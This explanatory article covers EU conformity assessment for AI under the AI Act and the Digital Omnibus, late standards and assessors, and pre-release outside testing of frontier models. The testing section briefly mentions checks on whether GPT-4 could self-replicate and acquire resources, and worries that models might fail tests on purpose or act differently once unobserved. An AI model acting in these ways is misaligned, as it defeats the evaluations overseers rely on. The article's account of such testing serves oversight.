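# Conformity assessment of AI systems before release, and the time available for testing

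## What conformity assessment means, and how it came to be applied to AI

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product, service, process or organisation meets requirements set in advance. Makers of toys, lifts and medical devices must complete it before selling their products in the European Union. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, extends the procedure to AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring. Separately, since 2022, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models have let outside organisations test some of those models before release. This testing began as a voluntary arrangement and produces a report rather than a certificate. A complaint about both practices is that the people checking an AI system rarely get enough time to do it properly.

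### Testing, inspection, audit, certification and accreditation

The vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write many of the world's technical standards together. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines the term as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. A specified requirement is a stated need or expectation. It can be detailed, such as a limit on the lead in a toy's paint, or general, such as a rule that the toy must not endanger a child. The demonstration can also be negative, so an assessor who shows that a toy breaks the rules has still carried out a conformity assessment.

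Testing means determining a characteristic of an object by a fixed procedure. For example, a laboratory might pull on a soft toy's plastic eye with a set force and record whether it comes off. Inspection leaves room for professional judgement where the requirement is general, as when an expert examines the finished toy and judges whether a child could choke on any part of it. In an audit, the auditor gathers information and compares it objectively with requirements known beforehand. Auditors often examine a management system, such as the factory's way of checking its raw materials.

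After any of these, someone has to review the results, decide whether they suffice and issue a statement. ISO/IEC call this statement a declaration when the manufacturer issues it and certification when an independent body does. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. A statement of conformity gives assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee, and it can lapse. The issuing body may repeat its checks, a practice ISO/IEC call surveillance, and may suspend or withdraw the statement if the product no longer meets the requirements.

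The vocabulary also classifies assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the product assesses it, either itself or through a consultant whose work it controls. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. Customers who check their suppliers are second parties, and ISO/IEC put regulators who act for consumers in the same category. Writers on AI tend to use "third-party" more loosely, for any tester outside the developer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of a government body's first year of testing, counts governments as third parties.

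### How EU product law uses standards

EU product laws specify what a product must achieve and leave most of the technical detail to standards. The European Commission (2007) traced this approach to a Council resolution of May 1985, which it called the founding document of the field. In 2008 the EU recast the approach as the New Legislative Framework. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes part of the framework as a set of reference provisions that lawmakers apply to each sector's law, so that the rules for toys resemble those for machinery. These provisions, contained in a 2008 EU decision, include a range of assessment procedures from which lawmakers choose those that suit the product.

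A harmonised standard is a European standard that one of three recognised organisations, CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, develops at the European Commission's request. Once the EU has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming the product meets the legal requirements the standard aims to cover. Using a harmonised standard is voluntary. *Conformity assessment*, an EU guide for businesses, says a manufacturer may instead rely on national standards or its own specifications, but must then explain in more detail how the product complies. *Presumption of conformity*, from KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety in standards, warns that a published reference does not guarantee that the standard covers all the necessary aspects.

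For toys, the standards also determine who assesses the product. Under the European Union's new Toy Safety Regulation, which will apply from August 2030, the manufacturer first analyses the toy's hazards, including small parts, flammability and radioactivity. If harmonised standards cover every relevant safety requirement and the manufacturer has applied them, it does the assessment itself. Common specifications, which the Commission can adopt where standards are missing or late, have the same effect. If no such standards exist, or the manufacturer has applied them only in part, it must go to a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to carry out third-party assessments. The notified body examines the design and issues a certificate, which comes up for review at least every five years, and sooner if the materials or the manufacturing process change.

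The current toy rules, from 2009, offer the same choice between self-verification and a notified body. The manufacturer stays responsible on either route, on the reasoning that it knows the design and production best. The European Commission explains that the CE marking on a toy is the manufacturer's own declaration that the toy meets the safety requirements. Many buyers mistake it for an official seal of approval.

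Without a standard, a manufacturer lacks guidance and may therefore also need an outside assessor, which delays the product if there are few assessors. The AI Act has a similar rule for biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces.

### A system with a purpose and a model without one

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Lawmakers kept nearly all of the product-safety approach, with its broad legal requirements, harmonised standards, notified bodies and CE marking. The Act requires conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring and education, and AI in some products that already need outside assessment, such as medical devices.

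The approach works reasonably well for an AI system with a set purpose. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The assessor knows what the software is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. A tester can collect a sample of applications, measure how often the software ranks them wrongly, and compare the error rates for men and women. People will disagree about how many errors are too many, but they can set a limit and test the software against it.

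A general-purpose model has no such list of uses. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in 2023, is a model, which is a very large set of learned numbers (called weights) that turn an input into an output. ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built on models of this kind, and other companies have built tutoring services, programming tools and customer-service agents on them. The same weights are used in all of these, and in ways that nobody foresaw during training.

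It is hard to define "meets the requirements" for a general-purpose model. ISO/IEC define validation as confirming that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use, and a general-purpose model has none. The AI Security Institute points out that users can also extend a model's abilities after release in unforeseeable ways, by writing better prompts, training it further or connecting it to software tools. The risk also depends on things outside the model, such as who wants to misuse it and what else they would need. In the institute's view, a proper standard for decisions about such models would need to clearly define the levels of risk and capability beyond which the outcome would be unacceptable without safeguards. In its first year, the institute had only begun to identify these thresholds. The EU's AI Act puts the duties for general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which does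 not require a conformity assessment or a CE marking.

### The outside testing of frontier models

Outside testers therefore ask narrower questions about a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. They ask whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it can carry out long tasks without a person in charge, and whether its safeguards hold when an expert tries to get around them.

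An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Some are automated sets of questions and tasks, which a tester can run quickly and in large numbers. In others, specialists test the model for days, or testers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and how well they do it with an ordinary internet search.

A model may do poorly on a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester prompted it badly. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Testers try different prompts, give the model tools, train it further on similar tasks, or break the safeguards that would make it refuse. If they train the model on the same tasks that they later score, the result overstates its ability, so the AI Security Institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate. The institute wrote that it still had a long way to go before it could claim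 to draw out as much ability as a well-motivated user might.

Testers also need to know which version of a model they have. Developers save versions of the weights, called checkpoints, during and after training. They often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so the checkpoint that testers receive may differ from the one that customers get. Release is the moment when people outside the company can use the model, through an app, a paid interface for programmers or a download of the weights. It is a less definite event than a toy going on sale, because employees may have used the model for some time before, and the developer can later add web search or further training options, which change what the model can do.

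The practice began with GPT-4. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it gave early versions to outside experts, including a team at the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, which examined whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. That team later became METR, an independent evaluator. Governments followed in November 2023, when the UK set up what is now the AI Security Institute. Within about a year, the institute had published results on four large language models, run several pre-release tests and begun joint testing with its American counterpart.

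None of this testing produced a certificate. In 2024 the AI Security Institute judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. It said that evaluations did provide a check on companies' claims and give companies a reason to try harder. Evaluation methods have developed since then, but this testing started far from the toymaker's process of written requirement, test and signed declaration.

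### The argument that there is not enough time

In its strongest form, the argument is that AI models reach the public on evidence that nobody would call adequate if they were free to choose the timetable. The reasoning is that a developer in competition with others chooses its own release date and keeps changing the model until close to that date, so outside testers get only the time that remains. The tests that could settle the most serious questions are slow because they need experts, repeated attempts and patient elicitation. A law could make developers wait, but one like the EU's depends on standards and assessors that arrive years after the technology they are for. Some of what the public most wants to know, such as whether a model will behave well in rare circumstances or once it is no longer under test, might not emerge in any period that a company or government would accept.

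The argument contains three separate claims, and each could be true without the others.

- The institutions are late. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission's consultations found delays in naming national authorities and assessment bodies, and no harmonised standards for high-risk systems. The Commission responded by proposing to postpone the high-risk rules, which were due to apply in August 2026, and the EU has since moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. Slowness is also normal in this field. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), a European standard takes six years on average, which the Commission wants to reduce to four. At the present average, a standard that experts had begun on the day of GPT-4's release would be ready in 2029.

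- The testing windows are short. A testing window is the period in which a tester has access to a model before its release. The AI Security Institute named tight timelines, above all before release, as a key challenge. It planned its work in tiers, from automated tests that take a few days to expert studies that take several weeks, with worrying results in a quick tier setting off a slower one. That plan fails if the window closes before the slow tier can start, or if the quick tests miss the warning sign. The institute listed the second possibility as an open scientific question.

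- Some properties could not be shown in any realistic window. One success is enough to prove that a model can do something dangerous. To prove that it cannot, a tester has to rule out every better prompt and tool that a determined user might find later. The institute also raised the concern that future systems might be manipulated to fail particular tests, in which case a low score would reveal little about what they can do.

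The claims call for different remedies. Late institutions need money, staff and perhaps simpler procedures, though their lateness matters less than it seems where developers can assess their own systems without a harmonised standard. If the testing period is too short, a rule could lengthen it, or testers could start earlier, on unfinished checkpoints. If the last claim holds, however, extra weeks before release would not be enough, and assurance would have to come from other sources, such as monitoring after release or examining the model's internal workings.

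## How the EU procedure for high-risk AI systems works

A company may sell a high-risk AI system in the EU only after someone has checked it against the requirements of the AI Act. For most sensitive uses, the company itself does the checking. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. An employer that builds a hiring tool for its own use is both.

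The provider first decides whether its system is high-risk. It then builds and tests the system to meet the requirements and compiles a technical file. The provider or an outside body then carries out the conformity assessment. If the system passes, the provider signs a declaration, applies the CE marking and, for most sensitive uses, enters the system in an EU database. In July 2026 the EU amended several of these steps through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that also postponed the high-risk rules. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the Act, merges the changes into the full text.

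### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Under Article 6, this applies when the system is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by an EU law listed in the Act's Annex I, such as the laws on lifts, toys and medical devices. That law must also require a third-party assessment of the product.

The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude software that only makes a product more efficient or convenient, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, software that works out the best order for a lift's stops is not a safety component under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). The Omnibus also took machinery out of this procedure. The Commission must instead add equivalent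 requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

Other systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. In biometrics, for example, the list includes systems that identify people at a distance but excludes those that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

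A provider may conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk because it does not materially influence anyone's decision. Article 6(3) allows this for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, and ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives sorting documents as an example. The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to automatically evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour, such as their performance at work. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning and register the system before selling it.

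A company that adapts a chat assistant built on a general-purpose model to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to complete the whole procedure.

### The requirements in Articles 9 to 15

The same seven articles apply whether the provider or an outside body does the assessment.

- Risk management (Article 9). The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It removes or reduces them through design where it can, adds safeguards for the rest, and has to judge the remaining risk acceptable. It repeats the exercise throughout the system's life, using what it learns from customers' use.
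- Data (Article 10). The data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider must look for biases that could lead to discrimination. For this it may process sensitive data such as ethnicity, but only if other data would not do the job, and it must delete them afterwards.
- Documentation (Article 11). The provider writes a technical file before the sale and keeps it up to date.
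- Logging (Article 12). The system records events automatically so that people can later trace what happened. The log of a remote biometric identification system must include when someone used it, which database it searched, which inputs led to a match and who verified the result.
- Transparency (Article 13). The instructions give the deployer the system's purpose, its measured accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, they also give its performance for particular groups of people.
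- Human oversight (Article 14). The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, overrule it and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. With remote biometric identification, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). The system must reach an appropriate level of each and keep it. It must withstand errors and attacks, such as tampering with the training data.

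Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before selling it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance. A threshold might be that the system makes the wrong decision in no more than 5% of cases. The Act sets no such figure for any use. Until harmonised standards supply the detail, each provider chooses its own figures and must be able to justify them.

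### The technical file

An assessor, whether inside or outside the company, works mainly from the technical file, whose contents are listed in Annex IV. The provider describes the system's purpose, its design and the reasons for the main design choices. It explains where the training data came from and how they were selected and labelled. It also sets out the test methods, the metrics and why they suit the system, and includes test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. The file covers risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. It also lists the harmonised standards the provider followed, or describes what the provider did instead.

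Smaller companies may use a simplified form for the technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. Every provider must keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

A provider that builds on another company's model may not know enough to complete the file. The Omnibus therefore requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the Omnibus also requires the original provider to hand over documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Companies that break these rules now risk a fine.

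### Who carries out the assessment

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers of systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III assess the systems themselves, under a procedure called internal control. In the eighth area, biometrics, a provider may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through the assessment required by the law for that product, with the AI Act's requirements added.

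| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | The provider | A notified body, usually of the provider's choice |
| Systems | All Annex III areas except biometrics, and biometric systems that fully follow the standards | Biometric systems that do not fully follow the standards, and others whose providers choose this route |
| Evidence | The provider's own file and procedures | The same, plus data, further tests and model access where the conditions allow |
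| Result | The provider's declaration | A certificate, then the provider's declaration |
| Later checks | The provider's own monitoring | Periodic audits, which may include new tests |
| Expiry | None | After four years at most, unless renewed |

Internal control consists of three checks. First, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. The quality management system is the provider's set of written procedures for designing and testing systems, handling data, managing changes and reporting incidents. The provider then examines the technical file to judge whether the AI system meets Articles 9 to 15. Finally, it verifies that its development process and monitoring plan for the AI system match the file.

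A notified body examines the same procedures and the same file. Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, it also gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary. It can require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

A notified body can get access to the trained model, including its parameters, only if it needs that access to assess conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means, and gives reasons for its request. Intellectual property and trade secret law still applies. These conditions protect the provider's most valuable asset, but an assessor who suspects a fault inside the model must first spend time on indirect methods.

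If the system fails, the notified body refuses the certificate and gives detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Retraining could take much longer than correcting the paperwork.

The Omnibus added a rule for a company that makes both a general-purpose model and a system based on it. If that system is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, as some biometric systems do, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for it. The Commission must delegate the work to a notified body, and the provider pays.

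### Declaration, marking and registration

After a successful assessment, the provider signs the EU declaration of conformity. The provider remains responsible for compliance even if a notified body has issued a certificate. It then adds the CE marking, which can be digital for a system delivered online. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the marking.

The provider of an Annex III system must also register it in an EU database before selling it. The entry includes the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and a copy of the declaration. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers. The authorities learn from the registration that a system exists, but the provider does not have to wait for their approval.

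### Example: a tool that screens CVs

Software that reads CVs and gives each applicant a suitability score is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, even if a human recruiter makes the final decision, according to Skadden. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) describes the test as whether a tool materially influences the employment decision. The exemption for minor tasks does not apply, because scoring applicants is profiling.

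The company itself assesses the tool. It might decide in advance that the tool must wrongly reject no more than 5% of qualified applicants, and that this rate must differ by no more than two percentage points between men and women. It tests the tool on a suitable sample of CVs, records the results in the technical file and completes the three checks of internal control.

The company sends nothing to an outside assessor, so only its own findings can block the sale. It enters the tool in the EU database and keeps the file. If the difference between men and women is four points, the tool fails the company's own test, and the company has to correct it before it can honestly sign the declaration. The company could also decide that its limit was too strict, but would then have to defend the new figure if anyone asked. The national market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules, can later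 demand the file and order the company to fix or withdraw the tool, but by then employers may have used it on thousands of applicants.

### Example: a system that identifies people at a distance

Suppose a company sells software that compares faces in camera footage with a database of photographs. Because the company has no harmonised standards or common specifications to follow, it must apply to a notified body.

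The company submits its technical file and the documents on its quality management system to the notified body. It also declares in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body, so it cannot try several at once and use the most lenient. The notified body might ask for the test photographs and check whether the software makes more mistakes with some groups of people than others. If the company tested too few faces from one group, the notified body could demand a larger test or run one itself. The company cannot sell the system without a certificate.

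If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body. The Act also lets the market surveillance authority permit the use of a system for a limited time before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. It may do so only after concluding that the system meets the requirements. In the most urgent cases, the police may start using the system and request permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results.

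### Example: AI inside a medical device

The third system marks suspected tumours on X-rays. EU medical device law generally requires a notified body to assess software that doctors use for diagnosis, so the system is also high-risk under the AI Act.

The notified body assesses the device and its AI together. The manufacturer submits one technical file that covers both laws and cannot sell the device if the notified body refuses certification. The Omnibus confirms that the notified body can examine data, require tests and, as a last resort, gain access to the model on the same conditions as in Annex VII. The notified body's home country must already have checked its independence and expertise, and the notified body must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

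Some product laws, such as the toy rules, let manufacturers assess their own products without an outside assessor if they follow harmonised standards. The Omnibus keeps this option for products with high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications for all of the AI requirements. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where a product law already gives equal or better protection, so that manufacturers need not meet similar requirements twice.

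### When the system changes

Providers often update AI systems after selling them. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the only user is an existing customer. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For example, extending the X-ray software from tumours to broken bones would change its purpose. Retraining it on newer images is harder to classify, because the average accuracy might rise while the accuracy for one group of patients falls. The manufacturer would have to test for this before it knew whether the change affected compliance.

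A provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance and describing them in the technical file, with test reports and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. The X-ray manufacturer might plan to retrain its software twice a year and release each new version only if it missed no more tumours than the last. For systems that continue to learn after sale, such changes are not substantial modifications under Article 43. Other planned updates are not substantial modifications either, because the general definition covers only changes that were not part of the first assessment.

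The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it a specific legal basis in December 2022. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA reviews every such plan, whereas in the EU a notified body would see the plan for the X-ray software but the maker of the CV tool would approve its own.

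After certification, a provider must inform the notified body of any change that could affect compliance. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Certificates last up to five years for AI in Annex I products and up to four for Annex III systems, and renewal requires a re-assessment. The notified body can suspend or withdraw a certificate before it expires. A provider that uses internal control has no certificate but must still keep the file and the declaration up to date.

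Systems that are on the market before the high-risk rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that the provider may keep selling units of the same model. A company that releases a system just before the deadline can therefore avoid the procedure as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. However, if the system is intended for use by public authorities, the company must comply by August 2030.

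### The dispute over self-assessment

One objection to internal control is that it lets a company with a financial interest in passing choose the tests, set the thresholds and judge the results. The Act uses this procedure for systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at university. A person rejected by a faulty system will seldom be able to discover the fault, and the company does not have to show the authorities any test results before selling the system.

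The provider also decides beforehand whether its system is high-risk at all. The Commission had proposed that providers who used the exemption should no longer have to register their systems. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected. They argued that documents available on request were no substitute for registration, since authorities need to see a system early enough to intervene. They also warned that providers might overuse the exemption in borderline cases. Lawmakers kept the registration duty in the Digital Omnibus but shortened the entry. Providers must still name the condition they rely on but no longer have to summarise their reasons, so an authority that doubts a provider's conclusion must ask for them.

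Lawmakers explained their choice of self-assessment in recital 125 of the Act. Professional certifiers had experience of product safety, but the listed uses involve different risks, such as discrimination, so lawmakers limited third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase". In its 2021 proposal, the Commission had argued that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop, and that internal checks with strong enforcement afterwards would be reasonable. That enforcement includes fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for large companies.

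These reasons concern the shortage of qualified assessors, so they will weaken as notified bodies gain experience. They do not show that a provider's own assessment is as reliable as an independent one. Article 43(6) of the Act lets the Commission extend assessment by notified bodies to the other seven areas, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Until it does, self-assessment means most providers do not have to wait for an outside assessor, but the company that wants to release the product also decides when it has tested enough.

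### Whether the Act sets a minimum testing time

The Act sets no minimum testing time for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires testing before sale but does not specify a number of days, test cases or hours of expert work. Annex VII sets neither a minimum period for a notified body's examination nor a deadline for its decision. The provider chooses which tests to run and how often, and must state these choices in its quality management system.

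The Act limits one kind of testing to six months, with one possible extension of another six months. The limit applies when a provider tests an unfinished high-risk system in real-world conditions outside a supervised programme.

The Act makes the sale depend on evidence rather than a waiting period. A provider whose system misses its thresholds must keep working on it until it meets them, however long that takes. How well this protects the public depends on the thresholds and tests. If the maker of the CV tool chose lenient thresholds and a small sample, it could finish testing in an afternoon, and nobody outside the company would have to review that choice before the first employer used the tool.

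## Why the EU's standards and assessment bodies are behind schedule

Before a notified body can assess its first AI system under the AI Act, European standards bodies have to turn the Act's general requirements into technical detail, and national governments have to appoint authorities that can approve assessors. Both tasks are late, so the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026.

### The steps before a third-party assessment

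The first three steps below produce a standard, and the last three produce an assessor.

1. The Commission sends a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, with a list of subjects and a deadline.
2. A joint committee of the two organisations, called JTC 21, drafts the standards. National standards bodies comment on the drafts and vote on them.
3. The Commission checks each finished standard against the Act. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, it submits the standard for citation in the Official Journal only if the text accurately reflects the law. The presumption of conformity starts with that citation.
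4. Each member state names a notifying authority, which designates notified bodies and monitors them.
5. A certification company that wants to become a notified body proves its competence, usually with a certificate from the national accreditation body.
6. The notifying authority designates the company for particular types of AI and informs the Commission and the other member states. The company can start work if none of them objects within two weeks, or within two months if it applied without an accreditation certificate.

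A country without a notifying authority cannot designate notified bodies, even if it has qualified companies. Late standards also make a shortage of assessors worse, because every company that sells face-recognition software needs a notified body until standards or common specifications exist. With no agreed measure, the notified body has to work out for itself what level of accuracy is sufficient.

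### One finished standard

The Commission sent its request for standards in May 2023, while the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act, and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and moved the deadline to August, which they also missed, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The original deadline allowed less than two years, in a system where standards take six years on average.

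In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts, already active in the committee, who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission again pressed the committee for the "long-overdue standards" when it met in Copenhagen a month later.

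A small group can write faster than a full committee, but fewer interests have a say in the draft. The complainant in a case before the European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU institutions, had already questioned the Commission about JTC 21's transparency rules and the range of experts on the committee. The committee's standards will influence how many errors a hiring tool may make and how a company should test for discrimination, so people outside the technology industry have good reason to want a part in the drafting, although wider consultation takes time.

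The first standard, EN 18286, covers the provider's quality management system. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. That was nearly three and a half years after the request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite of standards that applies to every sector.

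EN 18286 helps every provider with the first check of internal control, which concerns the company's procedures. It does not specify how accurate or robust the AI system itself must be. The standards for those requirements were still in development in late October, about ten weeks before the end of the target quarter. If CEN and CENELEC publish them by the end of December and the Commission again needs three months, companies will have them around April 2027, about eight months before the first high-risk duties apply. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

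The Commission can write common specifications when standards are late, but these were late too, and so was its guidance. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems are high-risk because officials wanted more time to work through comments. A draft was out by mid-June, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox.

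### Missing authorities and new assessors

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of their progress, found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. As of 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 member states had named both authorities, according to a table kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Another twelve had named one or had published plans, and six had named neither.

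In mid-June, only Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia had an authority that could designate notified bodies under the AI Act. The other two-thirds of member states, including France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, had none, which limited how many notified bodies there could be. Spain had set up a specialised AI supervisory agency in 2023, but its notifying authority still existed only in a draft law.

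The position improved in July, when Germany's implementing law cleared the Bundesrat, the upper chamber of the country's parliament. *KI-MIG*, a statement from TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's large testing companies, welcomed the law and called for the government to build up the new supervisory structures quickly.

*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, gives a more favourable account. It reports that every member state has complied with the duty to notify its market surveillance authorities, and that the EU's initial list has about 2,000 entries. Some governments may have sent names to the Commission before their parliaments had passed the necessary laws, which would explain part of the difference. Market surveillance authorities police products after sale, so a long list of them does not show that any country can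 approve an assessor.

Even a country with a notifying authority lacked some of what it needed to designate assessors. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on how to do this in November 2025, according to its proposal for the Digital Omnibus. A notifying authority must also use codes to state what each notified body is competent to assess, and the EU supplied the list of codes only in July 2026, in the Omnibus. The list has codes for each product law, for three kinds of biometric system and for eight types of AI technology. A notified body for the X-ray software in the earlier example might need one code for medical devices and another for AI that processes images. A particular kind of system could therefore have no notified body even if there were enough in total.

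The Omnibus offers shortcuts to companies that are already notified bodies under a product law. Where that law provides for it, they can submit one application and go through one assessment for designation under both that law and the AI Act. They may also assess high-risk AI in the products they assess before they are designated under the AI Act, on the conditions described earlier.

Notified bodies that use the second shortcut must apply for designation by 28 January 2028, but Article 43 of the amended Act sets no end date for their temporary power. According to a recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, the power should last 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end at about the same date. The AI rules for products start to apply six months later. If the recital is right, a notified body that applies at the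 deadline must obtain its designation within those six months to have the power to assess AI when the rules take effect.

No earlier EU product law created notified bodies for biometrics, so assessors of biometric systems need a new designation. The rules for these systems also apply eight months sooner than those for products.

### The postponement

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. The proposal originally made the start of the high-risk rules depend on the availability of standards or other support. Once the Commission confirmed that these were ready, companies would have had six months to comply for the uses listed in Annex III and twelve months for AI in products. The rules would have applied by set final dates even if the support never came. Two telecommunications associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, wanted a full year after the standards were in place.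 Another industry group, CCIA Europe, preferred fixed dates, Niestadt reports.

Lawmakers chose fixed dates, using the Commission's final ones. They moved the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have applied.

Fixed dates let companies plan, but the dates no longer depend on whether the standards exist. Under the recitals, the Commission should have the necessary support in place in good time. If it does not, companies will have to comply without standards or the EU will have to postpone the rules again.

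### The dispute over the delay

In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules because the standards, common specifications and guidance were late, and because national authorities were being set up late. They thought that applying the rules anyway would raise companies' costs more than was justified. They also wanted to prevent companies and authorities in different countries from interpreting the same requirements differently. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. SMEunited, which represents small firms, argued that its members could not be expected to comply before they had standards and official guidance.

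BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the delay, and non-governmental organisations and members of the public who answered the Commission's consultation disputed the need for it. They are concerned that companies will keep using these systems in the meantime. Duties that start in December 2027 cannot help someone whom a faulty hiring tool rejects earlier that year. The Commission published no separate impact assessment. It described the amendments as technical and said there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare, although keeping the original date was an obvious alternative.

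The Commission answered the charge that people would lose protection in its proposal. It said the amendments did not affect the Act's scope or the substance of its requirements, so the impact on fundamental rights should not change. EU laws on discrimination, data protection and product safety also continue to apply. A medical device still needs its usual certificate, and a rejected applicant can still sue for discrimination, though these laws help less when the applicant cannot discover the fault.

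The Commission's reply also leaves out the exemption for systems already on the market. The Omnibus postponed the exemption's cut-off date along with the rules, so any hiring tool that first goes on sale during the extra 16 months can stay outside the rules for as long as its design stays the same. For the people those tools assess, the postponement could last much longer than 16 months.

The case for delay is strongest where the law requires a notified body. If none exists, a company cannot legally sell its face-recognition software. The case is weaker in the seven areas where providers assess their own systems. A company that makes a hiring tool does not need a certificate or, strictly, a harmonised standard to measure whether its software wrongly rejects more women than men. Companies could have begun this work in August 2026 without standards, although it would have cost more and they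 would have chosen different limits. The EU postponed all the duties, though it could have postponed only those that depend on notified bodies.

### The precedent of medical devices

The EU has had a similar delay before. Its Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, set stricter requirements for devices and for the notified bodies that certify them. Every existing notified body had to apply for a new designation. The first received one in January 2019, more than a year after applications opened. The regulation was due to apply in May 2020, but lawmakers postponed it to May 2021 because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

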